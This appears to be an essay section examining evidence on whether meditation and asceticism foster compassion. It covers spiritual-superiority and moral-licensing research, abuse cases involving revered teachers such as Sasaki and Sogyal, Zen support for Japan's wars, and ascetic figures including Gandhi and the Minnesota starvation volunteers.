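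### Spiritual superiority

In *An Exploration of Spiritual Superiority*, the Dutch psychologists Vonk and Visser (2021) studied people who think they are spiritually wiser than others, which is different from simply thinking well of oneself. According to Scientific American's *The Science of Spiritual Narcissism*, they first asked psychologists, spiritual trainers and lay people to describe those who use spirituality to feel superior. They then wrote a short scale on which people rate, for example, how much they agree that they are more aware than most of what lies between heaven and earth, and that the world would be better if others had their insights.

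Three studies, with 533, 2,223 and 965 participants, used a scale that measures feelings of spiritual superiority. Scores correlated with self-esteem and more strongly with communal narcissism. People trained in "energetic" practices, such as energy healing and aura reading, consistently scored higher than people trained in mindfulness.

Ernst (2020), in *Energy healing aura reading mindfulness and meditation correlate with narcissism*, reports two explanations from Vonk and Visser for the link between spiritual training and feelings of superiority. Training may increase these feelings, because spiritual progress has no objective measure and people can easily believe they have made a lot of it. Alternatively, training may attract people who already feel superior and enjoy exploring their own thoughts at length. Both explanations predict that trained people will score higher, so a one-time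 survey cannot distinguish between them. The gap between aura readers and mindfulness trainees is also hard to interpret, because different people choose the two courses.

The Gebauer experiments help a little, because the same people rated themselves more highly just after practising, which self-selection can't explain. But they tested yoga and loving-kindness, and measured small changes in self-image, not contempt for people seen as less enlightened. Spiritual superiority may also have little to do with meditation. Sedikides and Gebauer (2021), in *Do religious people self-enhance?*, report that religious people overrate themselves especially on qualities that matter to their religion, such as being forgiving.

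Feeling superior could also make bypassing worse. *Fine Line Between Spirituality and Narcissism*, SPSP's summary of the superiority studies, describes how people can dismiss anyone who doesn't share their high opinion of themselves as not really understanding. Their supposed insights then become "a wall of defense". The husband who missed dinner would be defending himself this way if he concluded that his wife was less advanced than he was.

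### Moral licensing

In moral licensing, feeling that one has been good makes it easier to behave worse afterwards. Someone who has just spent an hour wishing happiness to all beings might feel that she has done enough good for the day and ignore a request for help.

In a 2009 experiment, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked students to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then invited them to give to charity. Those who used flattering words offered about $1, those who used neutral words nearly $3, and those who used unflattering words more than $5. The experiment had only 46 participants, and Blanken and colleagues later tried three times to replicate findings from the same paper and failed each time.

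Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies of licensing in 2015 and found an average effect size of 0.31, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. When Kuper and Bott reanalysed the evidence in 2019 and corrected for publication bias, the average fell to 0.18 or to about zero, depending on the method. Licensing may be real in some circumstances, but these results don't show that it is a strong or general tendency.

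Researchers do not seem to have shown that meditators experience moral licensing, in which feeling virtuous makes people freer to behave badly. The trials of helping behaviour offer indirect evidence against it, because they mostly tested people minutes after meditating, when licensing should be strongest, and on average found slightly more helping. Reduced guilt explains the results of Hafenbrack's guilt experiments, which resemble licensing, without any feeling of virtue. Loving-kindness meditation left people readier to make amends than a breathing exercise did, although it should make them feel more virtuous.

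Gebauer's findings could also suggest the opposite. After loving-kindness meditation, people said that being kind, helpful and free from greed was more central to them. This resembles a second-order desire, since they wanted more strongly to be people who care. Such a person might take pride in her kindness and also feel more obliged to live up to it.

### Pride, wellbeing and helping

Contemplative traditions have warned about this kind of pride for centuries. Evagrius told his monks that vainglory is hard to escape because whatever they do to destroy it gives them something new to be vain about. Gebauer and colleagues quote the yoga philosopher Sri Aurobindo, who told seekers to keep "a vigilant eye upon the deceits of the ego". Buddhists list conceit among the last failings to disappear and hold that only an arahant is free of it, so they should expect to find it in ordinary practitioners,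 even experienced ones. The studies therefore count more against the modern claim that a weekly class makes people humble than against these traditions. However, it is harder to show that the traditions cure pride than that they recognize it.

People may also benefit from feeling better about themselves. In *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Gebauer says that slightly overestimating oneself is healthy and gives people energy and optimism. His meditators felt happier and more purposeful after a session, and these gains were linked to higher self-enhancement. But the researchers measured wellbeing and self-enhancement at the same time, so a good mood might explain both. Greater wellbeing also does not show that a person treats others better.

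Feeling superior does not necessarily make people less helpful. A woman who thinks herself the kindest person in her street may still bring soup to a sick neighbour. The studies described here did not measure self-enhancement and observed helping in the same people, so they cannot show whether the proudest practitioners help less. Loy and colleagues describe research by Naderi in which communal narcissists behaved in more environmentally friendly ways, but only when other people could see it or when it required no sacrifice. If the same holds for kindness, pride would do least to encourage it at home, where few people are watching and small sacrifices, such as getting back in time for dinner, come up every day.

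## Why have some revered meditation teachers abused students or supported war?

Some famous meditation teachers have beaten or sexually exploited their students, and many Zen masters supported Japan's wars in the first half of the twentieth century. Students believe such teachers have progressed further than almost anyone, so these cases suggest that long practice doesn't reliably deepen concern for others. A revered teacher may also have nobody who dares to tell them they are wrong.

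After a decade of sex scandals in American meditation centres, a writer in Zen Bow (1991), published by the Rochester Zen Center, described people who had begun to question the value of Buddhist practice and to wonder what such conduct implied about a teacher's enlightenment.

Some cases against teachers rest on an independent investigator's findings or on admissions by the teacher or his organisation, while others rest only on untested allegations. None of the findings below came from a criminal court, which would have required stronger proof.

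### Joshu Sasaki

Joshu Sasaki, a Japanese Zen master, began teaching in the United States in the early 1960s and was still abbot of his organisation, Rinzai-ji, at 105. Shari Young, one of his first American students, joined his Los Angeles centre at 19. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sex abuse allegations surround L.A. Buddhist teacher* (2013), she says he groped her during their private meetings. She was confused and went along with it, then left after nearly a year.

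Other accusations were similar. In *Everybody Knows*, Eshu Martin (2013) accused Sasaki of repeatedly groping women during formal interviews, where a Zen student meets the teacher alone. He also accused Sasaki of interfering in his students' marriages. (This Martin is a former monk, not the researcher who interviewed people in PNSE.) According to HuffPost's *Joshu Sasaki and the Challenge of Sex Scandals in the Zen Community*, the sexual encounters often began in these interviews.

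Three Buddhist teachers with no connection to Sasaki formed a council to investigate. They interviewed 25 of his current or former students, according to a newspaper article preserved on the website News Sniffer. According to Gallagher (2013), they concluded that the assaults had happened and that Sasaki's attempts to explain them as part of his teaching went against Buddhist tradition. They also suggested, as an estimate rather than a finding, that he might have abused hundreds of people over several decades.

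Senior teachers in Sasaki's community then published an open letter, which the Buddhist magazine Tricycle reprinted. "Sadly, we cannot deny these accusations," they wrote, adding that the community had struggled with his misconduct for much of his American career.

### Sogyal Rinpoche

Sogyal Rinpoche, a Tibetan teacher also known as Sogyal Lakar, founded the international Buddhist organisation Rigpa. In July 2017, eight former students wrote a letter accusing him of physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Rigpa's British and American boards hired a London law firm to investigate, and he retired that August.

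The lawyer Karen Baxter led the investigation reported in *Outcome of an Investigation into Allegations Made Against Sogyal Lakar* (2018). She took evidence from 22 witnesses and upheld an allegation only if she thought it more likely than not to be true. Thirteen witnesses, including senior students who still supported Sogyal, said he had hit them. These supporters mostly described taps and soft punches, but others described daily beatings. One attendant estimated that he had beaten her more than 200 times in four years. She said he once punched her in the stomach ten days in a row, each time after coming back from seeing a girlfriend.

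In August 2016, Sogyal punched a nun in front of several hundred people as she set down a stool for him. A witness sitting nearby heard the air go out of her. The nun later called it a soft punch and said she had cried for an unrelated reason. Baxter found her wording strikingly similar to the senior students' and suspected a "party line".

Baxter concluded that Sogyal had seriously abused some members of his inner circle physically, sexually and emotionally. She thought he often hit people out of frustration, and that the violence did harm even if he sometimes meant it as teaching. She did not uphold every allegation, and found insufficient evidence that he had had sexual relationships with girls under 16.

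Sogyal, who had cancer, did not meet Baxter. He wrote to her that he was truly sorry if he had harmed anyone, but that he had never knowingly set out to do so and found it hard to recognise himself in the accusations. Baxter did not count his failure to deny them for or against him, since he had said publicly that he would not defend himself against attack. His letter is at most a partial admission, but it may have been sincere, because a teacher, like the retired doctor who did not notice his own distress, can be a poor judge of his own behaviour.

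Britain's charity regulator, the Charity Commission, later found misconduct and mismanagement at Rigpa's British charity, disqualified one former trustee and removed another trustee. According to Rigpa Fellowship's *Safeguarding & Governance Report*, its inquiry ended in November 2020, more than a year after Sogyal's death.

### Three leaders of one community

The community now called Shambhala has had trouble with three successive leaders. Tricycle recounts that its founder, the Tibetan teacher Chögyam Trungpa, had sex with many of his students. His successor, Ösel Tendzin, took over in 1987 and infected some members of the community with HIV. At least one of them later died of AIDS, and Tendzin died of complications from the virus in 1990. The third leader was Trungpa's son, Sakyong Mipham.

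In 2018, a group called Buddhist Project Sunshine published allegations of sexual misconduct against Mipham. He stepped aside that July and, according to The Denver Channel, told his followers that some of his past relationships had caused "harm", but he admitted less than his accusers alleged.

Shambhala's interim leaders hired a Canadian law firm, Wickwire Holm. Its investigator, Selina Bath, heard from 100 people, 42 of them about alleged sexual misconduct, according to Tricycle. According to ThinkProgress, there were ten reports about Mipham and 20 about other leaders, and she investigated only three. She found it "more than likely" that Mipham had committed sexual misconduct in the two cases against him, but did not substantiate the third, which concerned another leader. Shambhala's *Report to the Community on the Wickwire Holm Claims Investigation* (2019) lists the reports she did not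 investigate, which remain allegations.

### Kornfield's survey

These cases came to light because they were scandalous, so they can't show how common such conduct is. Jack Kornfield, an American Buddhist teacher, tried to find out by surveying 54 spiritual teachers, 48 of them men, and published the results in *Yoga Journal* in 1985. Bartone (2015) reports in *Rising Up to End Sexual Abuse in Buddhist Communities* that 63% of the Buddhist teachers surveyed had had sexual contact with students, including over 85% of those who were not celibate.

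Bartone's first figure, 63%, seems to be mislabeled. The sample included 45 Buddhists and nine Hindu or Jain swamis. No whole number of people out of 45 comes to 63%, but 34 out of 54 does, so the figure probably covers the swamis as well.

A survey of 54 people who agreed to discuss their sex lives is also weak evidence about teachers in general. It doesn't show how many of the relationships did harm, since a teacher who married a former student would count the same as one who groped dozens of women. Kornfield himself told Tricycle that the problem is not sex itself but leaders misusing their authority to get it.

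Kornfield's figure can be compared only roughly with those for other professions, because the samples and questions differ so much. *Sexual Intimacy in Psychology Training* surveyed 481 American psychotherapists, fewer than half of those approached, and found that 19% of the men and 8% of the women reported sexual contact with students they had taught. AdvocateWeb describes a 1988 survey of evangelical ministers in which 12% admitted to intercourse with someone other than their spouse, though not necessarily a member of their congregation. Kornfield's figure is far higher than either, which would be surprising if practice strongly protected teachers from this temptation.

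### Enlightenment in the service of war

Support for Japan's wars was widespread among Buddhist leaders, so the evidence about war does not depend on a few scandals. *Zen at War* (Victoria, 2006; first published in 1997) made this history widely known. The cover of the second edition shows monks at Eiheiji, one of the two head monasteries of the Sōtō Zen school, doing compulsory military training in 1938.

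Some teachers presented obedience as a spiritual achievement. Harada Daiun, a famous Zen master, wrote in 1939 that a soldier who marches when ordered to march, and shoots when ordered to shoot, shows "the highest wisdom of enlightenment" (quoted in Baran, *Zen Holy War?*). In 1943, a Sōtō priest wrote that the spirit of Japan's suicide pilots came from "the denial of the individual self", and claimed that Zen had always called this change in the mind complete enlightenment (quoted in Wise Attention, *Rude Awakenings*, 2014).

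The reasoning behind such claims seems to go roughly like this:

1. A soldier hesitates because he is afraid for himself or thinks about what he is doing.
2. Zen training loosens attachment to the self and teaches people to act without that inner commentary.
3. So a soldier who kills or dies without hesitating is acting as an enlightened person would.

The wartime writers applied the doctrine of no-self only to the soldier's fear for himself, but Śāntideva's argument from no-self would have covered the enemy's pain too. A soldier may also hesitate because he doesn't want to kill, rather than out of selfishness.

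Revered meditation teachers had also supported war before the Second World War. Shaku Sōen, the abbot of a major Zen monastery, had received formal recognition of his enlightenment unusually early, at 25. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, he volunteered as a chaplain so that soldiers could die confident that their task was "great and noble". He wrote that Japan was fighting for "no egotistic purpose", but *The "Negative Side" of D. T. Suzuki's Relationship to War* (Victoria, 2010) points out that Japan was fighting Russia for control of Korea, which it annexed in 1910.

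### The dispute over D. T. Suzuki

Sōen's student D. T. Suzuki became the best-known interpreter of Zen in the West, so Victoria's charges against him were especially controversial. In his first book (1896), Suzuki wrote that soldiers who regard their lives "as light as goose feathers" and die without regret are practising religion in a time of emergency. Victoria notes that the goose-feather phrase came from the emperor's instructions to the armed forces. In a 1938 passage that thezensite reproduces, Suzuki wrote that a soldier need only "go straight forward and crush the enemy".

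Satō (2008), in *D. T. Suzuki and the Question of War*, defends Suzuki. Satō, a Buddhist priest who had worked under Suzuki's guidance in the 1960s, checked Victoria's quotations against the Japanese originals. He argues that Suzuki's 1896 book concerned defensive war, and that Suzuki wrote it a month before his first awakening. Suzuki's main 1938 essays on the warrior code were in English, which would have been an odd choice for rousing Japanese soldiers. The essays admire a swordsman who avoided a fight by luring a boastful challenger onto an island and rowing away.

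Suzuki's letters are stronger evidence. In August 1941, he told a former student that the war was certain to take Japan "to the brink of destruction". In a poem he sent to a friend the next year, he told those who acted as demons in the name of the state that he despised them. Former students remembered him telling conscripts to come back alive, even as prisoners of war. A priest recorded that speech from his father's account, but others recalled it in nearly the same words.

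Victoria replied that Satō had been selective too. He quoted a letter from February 1904, more than seven years after Suzuki's awakening, in which Suzuki called Japan's first naval victories "a brilliant start". The passage Satō had quoted, in which Suzuki expressed distress at the casualties, came months later. Victoria also asked why enlightenment had not helped Suzuki or his master see beyond the nationalism of their day. He said his article was not meant to be balanced.

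In a 2010 rejoinder, *Brian Victoria and the Question of Scholarship*, Satō and Kirchner said that Victoria had dropped several of his main charges and had misrepresented his sources. For example, they said he had taken a 1941 remark about "what we are experiencing today" as support for the war with China, but had added the reference to China himself, in brackets.

On this evidence, Suzuki was not enthusiastic about the war by 1940. His earlier record is more mixed, and even his later opposition was mostly private. From 1941 to 1945 he wrote 191 short newspaper pieces on Zen, and almost none mentioned the war. Opposing it openly was dangerous. Satō cites Ichikawa Hakugen, a left-wing Buddhist critic of the government who eventually wrote in support of the war because he feared police torture.

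Satō and Victoria agree that the Zen establishment helped make Japan's atrocities possible. Satō describes the meditative state as value-neutral and says it can let people who misuse it kill without guilt. Suzuki had written in 1938 that Zen could be found "wedded to anarchism or fascism, communism or democracy". Victoria accepts that Zen meditation is value-neutral but, as Tricycle quotes him, insists that a value-neutral practice "is NOT Buddhist meditation".

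*Zen as a Cult of Death* (Victoria, 2013) recounts how several Zen branches, including the Myōshinji branch of the Rinzai school, acknowledged this history after Victoria's books appeared. Sanbō Kyōdan, a small group founded by Harada's pupil Yasutani, apologised, and its leader Jiun Kubota said that what Victoria had written was "mostly right".

### Why practice did not prevent it

Satō and Victoria both suggest that insight and ethics need separate training. This fits the PNSE interviews, in which people mostly kept their old habits and opinions, and Chen and Jordan's experiment with ethical teaching. But a lack of ethical teaching can't be the whole explanation, because Sogyal defended himself by citing the rule against harming people, and every Zen priest knew that Buddhism forbids killing.

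Power without accountability explains a good deal of the abuse, and it might lead anyone to behave badly, whether or not they meditate. Sogyal's attendants worked without pay, and some slept on the floor of his room and got about three hours' sleep a night. He taught that breaking the sacred bond between student and teacher was the worst thing a student could do and would lead to hell, and many witnesses believed that criticising him would break it. Baxter found that senior people in Rigpa knew of at least some of the abuse and failed to act. According to Eshu Martin, people who confronted Sasaki at Rinzai-ji often left or were driven out.

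Zen leaders' support for the war is a different problem from the abuse of students, because these leaders had too little independence from the state. Fear and patriotism probably account for much of their support, but that is still hard to reconcile with the claim that deep practice frees people from fear and self-interest.

Some of the abusers may have been drawn to teaching by the admiration and access it offers. Young's account dates from soon after Sasaki arrived in the United States, so years of American fame can't have corrupted him. But he had already been a Zen priest in Japan, and his behaviour before he had any authority is unknown. At Shambhala, three troubled leaders in a row might reflect the way the community chose its leaders, the example its founder set, or the lack of anyone to restrain them. Without evidence of what these men were like before they had authority, it is hard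 to tell whether authority corrupted them or people already inclined to abuse became leaders.

Another possibility is that the teachers were never as transformed as their followers thought. Zen relies on masters to recognise enlightenment in their students, and Victoria (2015), in *Ethical Critique of Wartime Zen*, asks what happens to a line of teachers if one of them wasn't enlightened. The students he certified may not be either. This explanation is plausible, but it can become an excuse. If any serious misconduct proves that a teacher was not enlightened, then enlightened teachers are good by definition. This doesn't help a student choose a teacher, because she can't tell in advance whether a teacher is enlightened.

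Doctrine can also weaken the reactions that stop people from doing harm or allowing it. A former instructor at Rigpa told Baxter that when Sogyal humiliated someone, students learned to "let go" of their disgust as a passing feeling, without considering that it might be a sign of something wrong. They had also learned to see his anger as "wrathful compassion". In a recorded teaching, Sogyal told an attendant that "the harder I hit you, the deeper the connection". In this kind of spiritual bypassing, students used doctrine to excuse their teacher's behaviour. Hafenbrack's experiments suggest that secular practice can also weaken a useful unpleasant feeling, in this case guilt.

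In Rigpa, doctrine seems to have done more to keep witnesses quiet than to cause the violence, which often followed Sogyal's quarrels with his girlfriends. In wartime Japan, too, doctrine may mostly have justified what people would have done anyway. Satō points out that the warrior code was central to Japanese military culture long before Suzuki wrote about it, and armies with no connection to Zen have also persuaded young men to die for their country.

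### What follows about practice in general

If Sogyal's practice was deep, his case alone refutes the claim that deep practice guarantees goodness. Anyone who denies that it was deep has to explain how so many experienced students misjudged him. Either way, a reputation for wisdom and years of meditation do not guarantee that a teacher is safe.

The cases do not show that practice makes people worse. Suppose 10 in 100 meditation teachers exploit their students. If 10 in 100 similar people would do the same when given similar power, practice has made no difference. If 20 would, practice has halved the problem, and if only five would, it has doubled it. Newspapers would report much the same scandals in all three situations, and nobody seems to have measured either rate well enough to tell which situation is real. Famous teachers are also unusual, so even a good estimate for them would reveal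 little about someone who meditates at home and has no followers.

In an essay in *Zen* on Buddhist resistance, Victoria notes that clergy of other faiths have, with few exceptions, supported their own countries' wars. Japanese Buddhism also had exceptions, such as Takenaka Shōgen, who called war a crime. The comparison is rough, but if Zen masters were about as likely as priests and rabbis to support their country's wars, their training did little to protect them from the pressure to conform, though there is no sign that it made them more warlike than other clergy.

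## Does extreme self-denial make people more compassionate?

Sasaki and Sogyal used their authority to get sex or unpaid work from their students. Ascetics renounce sex, comfort and property, so they should at least have fewer reasons to exploit people. But someone can stop taking things from others without caring about them more. Self-denial might even make him care less, since being preoccupied with food makes it harder to think about other people.

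The hardships that ascetics accept range from a day of pain to a lifetime of celibacy. When a whole community shares a short hardship, its members seem to become more generous or lenient, at least for a while. Months of hunger make people withdrawn. Evidence about lifelong ascetics comes mostly from biographies, which describe great charity and coldness, sometimes in the same person.

### What ascetics hope to gain

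The word "asceticism" comes from the Greek *askēsis*, which meant athletic exercise, and many ascetics see self-denial as training for the will. Someone who can refuse a meal when hungry may find it easier to keep his temper or turn down a bribe. Saint Paul compared himself to a runner who disciplines his body. He also recommended celibacy because an unmarried man can think about God without having to think about pleasing a wife.

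Other ascetics want to share the life of the poor. Francis of Assisi, a rich cloth merchant's son, gave up his property and cared for lepers. In 1943 the French philosopher Simone Weil, ill with tuberculosis in England, refused to eat more than she believed people in occupied France were getting. She died that August. Going hungry didn't get food to anyone in France, and it can't have been what made her care about the French, because she did it out of concern for them.

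Another aim is to atone for one's sins through pain. *The Fire-Walker's High* describes an experiment in which Bastian and colleagues tested something close to this. People who had recalled doing something unethical were more likely to inflict pain on themselves than people who had not, and they rated the pain as more intense. Afterwards they felt less guilty than people who had no chance to hurt themselves. So penance can relieve guilt, but it does nothing for the person who was wronged. Like the breathing exercise in Hafenbrack's experiments, it might even make the penitent less inclined to make amends.

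A stronger will and freer attention do not necessarily benefit other people, since a general could use both to win a war of conquest. Of the four aims, only solidarity with the poor is directly about other people.

### Why the Buddha stopped starving himself

In an early discourse, the Buddha recalls trying to reach awakening by tormenting his body. He held his breath until his head ached violently, then ate so little that he could feel his backbone through the skin of his belly. He decided that nobody could take such practices further and that they had not worked. He then remembered a calm, happy state he had entered as a boy sitting under a tree. He thought he could not regain it with a starved body, so he ate some rice and porridge. Five ascetics who had been attending him left in disgust.

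According to tradition, he gave his first sermon to those five men, rejecting both the pursuit of pleasure and self-torment and teaching a middle way between them. His monks still led austere lives by most people's standards. They were celibate, owned very little and did not eat after noon. But he refused when his cousin Devadatta asked him to make stricter rules compulsory, such as living in the forest for life and never eating fish or meat.

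The Buddha gave up starvation because it did not lead to awakening, and he did not claim that it had made him less kind. But a similar practical objection applies to kindness, because nursing the sick takes strength and attention, and a starving person has little of either.

### Judging saints by their fruits

The American psychologist and philosopher William James proposed judging religious lives by their results. *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (James, 1917), a book of lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1901 and 1902, first describes what he calls the fruits of religion and then evaluates them. He did not think the origin of a saint's fervour settled its value. Whether a vision came from God or from a fever, he wanted to know what the person went on to do.

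Some of James's examples are extraordinarily charitable people. Francis of Assisi kissed lepers, and other saints are said to have cleaned patients' sores with their tongues, which James found admirable but hard to read about. He thought such people did good because they treated others as better than they were, and some of those others then improved. He also defended voluntary poverty, arguing that the educated people of his day were so afraid of being poor that they did not dare support unpopular causes.

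James's main example of devotion gone wrong is Louis Gonzaga, the son of an Italian noble family, who vowed lifelong virginity at about ten. Gonzaga avoided looking at women and disliked being alone even with his mother. He joined the Jesuits at 17 against his father's wishes. When his father died soon afterwards, Gonzaga saw the death as a favour to him from God and sent his grieving mother stiff letters of spiritual advice. If someone asked how many brothers and sisters he had, he had to stop and count. James thought Gonzaga's mind was too small for his devotion, so Gonzaga spent his energy on keeping himself pure and was of little use to anyone.

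Yet Gonzaga died at 23 of an illness he caught while nursing plague victims in Rome. By James's own test, which judges saints by their results, that should count heavily in his favour. His motive is less clear. In hospitals he sought out the most disgusting work and took soiled bandages out of his companions' hands, which helped the patients but also mortified his own senses. A patient might not care which motive was stronger. But James's test measures how useful a saint was, and a man could be very useful to the sick while mainly concerned with his own soul.

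### Nietzsche and Wolf on the saint's motives

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche was far more suspicious of ascetics. In the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he accepts that some self-denial is merely practical. A philosopher may avoid marriage to protect his work, much as an athlete avoids sex before a contest, and Nietzsche sees no virtue in either. He mainly criticizes the priest who preaches self-denial to people who are suffering.

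Nietzsche argues that people who suffer want to find someone to blame and hurt. Priests tell them that they themselves are to blame, so they turn their cruelty inward through guilt, fasting and self-punishment, and get some satisfaction from it. He thinks this self-punishment lasts because it gives their pain a meaning, and people can bear almost any suffering that has a meaning. In his view, priests also prescribe small acts of kindness because helping someone gives the helper a pleasant feeling of superiority.

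Bastian's experiment supports one part of this, since guilty people hurt themselves and felt better. But they were responding to something they remembered doing, rather than venting a built-up urge to be cruel. Nietzsche's theory is also hard to test because it can explain both gentleness toward others, if an ascetic has turned all his cruelty on himself, and harshness, if some of it has escaped. Nietzsche regarded compassion itself as a danger, so he was not criticizing ascetics for lacking it.

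In *Moral Saints* (1982), the American philosopher Susan Wolf takes the saint's goodness for granted and asks whether anyone should want to be like that. She imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. He spends his time feeding the hungry and raising money for Oxfam, so he never reads Victorian novels, learns the oboe or improves his backhand. Wolf thinks he would also be too nice to enjoy cynical humour.

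Wolf describes two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint is happy because others are happy, and she suspects that he fails to see much of what makes life good. The Rational Saint wants the same pleasures as everyone else but gives them up out of duty, and she wonders whether self-hatred or fear of damnation is driving him. Someone who starves himself for the poor is more like the Rational Saint. If Wolf is right about the Rational Saint's motives, such a person may help the poor a great deal even though his deepest motive isn't concern for them.

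### Gandhi

Mohandas Gandhi, who led the movement against British rule in India, is a good test of these doubts because he practised severe self-denial and also spent his life on other people's causes. George Orwell reviewed Gandhi's autobiography in January 1949, a year after Gandhi was assassinated, and listed the rules Gandhi thought indispensable for anyone who wanted to serve God or humanity: avoid meat, alcohol, tobacco and spices, and have sex only to conceive children, if at all. Gandhi took a vow of celibacy in his middle thirties. He wanted to get rid of sexual desire as well as abstain from sex, and he believed this required a special diet and frequent fasting.

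Orwell thinks that Gandhi's most important rule is the one against close friendships and exclusive loves. Gandhi argued that loyalty to a friend can lead a person to do wrong, and that a person who loves all humanity cannot prefer anyone in particular. Orwell accepts both points but replies that, for ordinary people, love means nothing unless it means loving some people more than others.

Gandhi's principles affected his family. In his autobiography, he describes three occasions when a doctor prescribed animal food for his wife or one of his children and he was prepared to let the patient die rather than give it. He let the patients choose, though Orwell suspects that he put a good deal of moral pressure on them. All of them survived. Gandhi's eldest son, Harilal, wanted to study law in England as his father had done. Gandhi did not support him, and Harilal later broke with the family and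 drank heavily. When Gandhi's wife Kasturba was dying of pneumonia in 1944, Gandhi argued against giving her repeated penicillin injections and their son Devadas gave way, though she might have died even with the drug.

Gandhi could also be harsh before he took his vow. In about 1898, he insisted that Kasturba empty the chamber pot of a clerk whose parents were untouchables, and that she do it cheerfully. When she wept, he dragged her to the gate to throw her out, then felt ashamed and stopped. He was bullying his wife while defending a man whom most Hindus of his caste despised. This happened years before the vow, so celibacy can't have caused it.

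In the winter of 1946–47, Gandhi, then 77, was walking through Noakhali in Bengal to make peace after Muslims there had attacked Hindus. He asked his grandniece Manu, who was in her late teens, to sleep naked beside him so that he could test whether he had overcome sexual desire. He believed that any impurity in himself weakened his power to stop the violence. Manu agreed, and later wrote of him as a mother to her. But she depended on him and he was revered across India, so her agreement is weak evidence that she was free to refuse. His interpreter, Nirmal Kumar Bose, objected that Gandhi was ignoring the effect of the tests on the women involved, and left his service, though he did not accuse Gandhi of making advances.

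Unlike Sasaki, who hid his conduct, Gandhi was open about the tests, but he was using another person to learn something about himself. James similarly complained that Gonzaga was too concerned with his own purity to care much about his mother's grief.

Gandhi's readiness to suffer may also have affected what he asked of others, since a man who has trained himself not to fear death may underestimate how bad it is for people who haven't. Orwell reports that when asked in 1938 about the Jews of Germany, Gandhi replied that they should commit collective suicide to rouse the world against Hitler. In 1942, he accepted that non-violent resistance to a Japanese invasion might cost several million lives. Orwell admired the honesty of these answers but thought Gandhi's methods were hopeless against a ruthless dictator (Oxford University Press blog, 2022).

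Orwell concludes that "sainthood is also a thing that human beings must avoid". He suspects that the main motive for non-attachment is a wish to escape the pain of living, and above all to escape love, which is hard work. Welwood reached much the same view of some of his Buddhist clients. Neither man could show that this motive is the usual one, and it seems doubtful in Gandhi's case, since someone who wanted to escape painful dealings with people would be unlikely to choose his career.

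The best defence of Gandhi is that India needed impartiality in 1947, when Hindus and Muslims were killing each other partly out of loyalty to their own people. That September, Gandhi fasted in Calcutta until leaders of both communities promised to keep the peace. In January 1948 he fasted in Delhi until leaders there promised to protect Muslims and their mosques. A man who put his own community first could hardly have held those fasts. Twelve days after the second one ended, a Hindu nationalist who thought him too favourable to Muslims shot him dead. Orwell, who never much liked Gandhi, credits him with great physical courage and with approaching a millionaire, a half-starved labourer and a British soldier in much the same way.

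This defence is convincing about Gandhi's concern for strangers, but it does not answer the criticisms of Harilal or Bose. His case suggests that a person can widen his concern and still treat those closest to him badly, which a measure of charity towards strangers would not detect. It does not show that self-denial made him care about strangers, because Orwell sees a deep moral earnestness in him almost from childhood, long before the vow, and Gandhi adopted his stricter rules gradually.

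### Starving so that others could eat

During the Second World War, researchers starved a group of volunteers to learn how to feed people after a famine. They published their first results in *Experimental Starvation in Man* (Keys, Brozek and colleagues, 1945). All the volunteers were conscientious objectors, and the churches that recommended them had chosen men with a special interest in relief work. According to *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005), 36 men took part, and the 1945 report covers the 34 who completed the six months of starvation.

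For three months the men ate normally while the researchers tested them. For the next six months they ate, on average, 1,395 fewer calories a day, while walking regularly and doing chores. They lost 24% of their body weight. They also attended classes for about 25 hours a week, mainly on foreign relief and social service.

As the men starved, they lost interest in each other and found social contact "too much trouble", too tiring or dull. Each man talked mostly about his own symptoms and weight. They became irritable and sometimes felt like hitting someone, but did not. They had volunteered out of concern for the hungry, but towards the end they became too weak and apathetic to go on learning how to help them, and the study programme largely collapsed.

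Keys and colleagues considered whether living as experimental subjects might have made the men self-absorbed. They had kept other groups in the laboratory for long periods and had seen nothing like the same withdrawal. That comparison is informal, and the researchers did not test whether the men became less willing to help someone. The men had lost much of the feeling and attention that usually go with concern for others, but they still kept to the diet for six months, despite worsening hunger, for the sake of strangers.

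The experiment also suggests that a desire does not always fade when a person stops satisfying it. The men's desire for food grew until many of them thought and talked about little else, and some had nightmares in which they broke the diet and felt terrible remorse. But their interest in sex disappeared early, so Gandhi was probably right that fasting helps with celibacy. Desert monks such as Evagrius had recommended hunger for the same purpose. An ascetic who fasts for this reason, however, becomes preoccupied with food instead.

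These changes receded in most cases once the men ate properly again, according to *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation*. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* notes that social norms also break down in real famines. But people in famines have also lost their security and often their relatives, so the Minnesota men are better evidence of what hunger does by itself.

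### Painful rituals and donations

At the Hindu festival of Thaipusam in Mauritius, some devotees sing and pray together. Others perform the *kavadi*, in which they pierce their skin with needles and hooks and carry heavy decorated structures to a temple. In 2013, the anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues published a study of people at the festival. It had 86 participants, according to Aarhus University's *IMC Researchers Published in Psychological Science*. Each participant received 200 rupees, about two days' wages for an unskilled worker, for answering questions, and could then give some of it anonymously to charity.

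People who took part in a painful piercing ritual gave almost twice as much as people who had sung and prayed, according to *Pain makes people more charitable* (2013). In UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, Xygalatas says they gave over twice as much. The more painful people said the ritual was, the more they gave. Friends and relatives who only watched the piercing gave as much as the people who went through it.

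Self-denial probably doesn't explain the result, because the spectators gave generously without having denied themselves anything. They may have given because they had just watched someone they loved suffer, or because the event was so intense. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to the *kavadi*, and families that take part in it may differ from those that prefer to sing. The study doesn't show whether the donors were still more generous a month later.

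Rees's *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* reports that the researchers linked the effect to identity, concluding that the intensity of the ritual strengthened people's sense of being Mauritian, which includes people of other religions. The devotees may also want recognition. Xygalatas argues that people who invest more in a ritual earn more respect. PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective* (2022) describes his later finding that richer devotees carried larger and more expensive offerings, while poorer ones had more piercings and had them more often. Status can't fully explain the donations, because they were anonymous.

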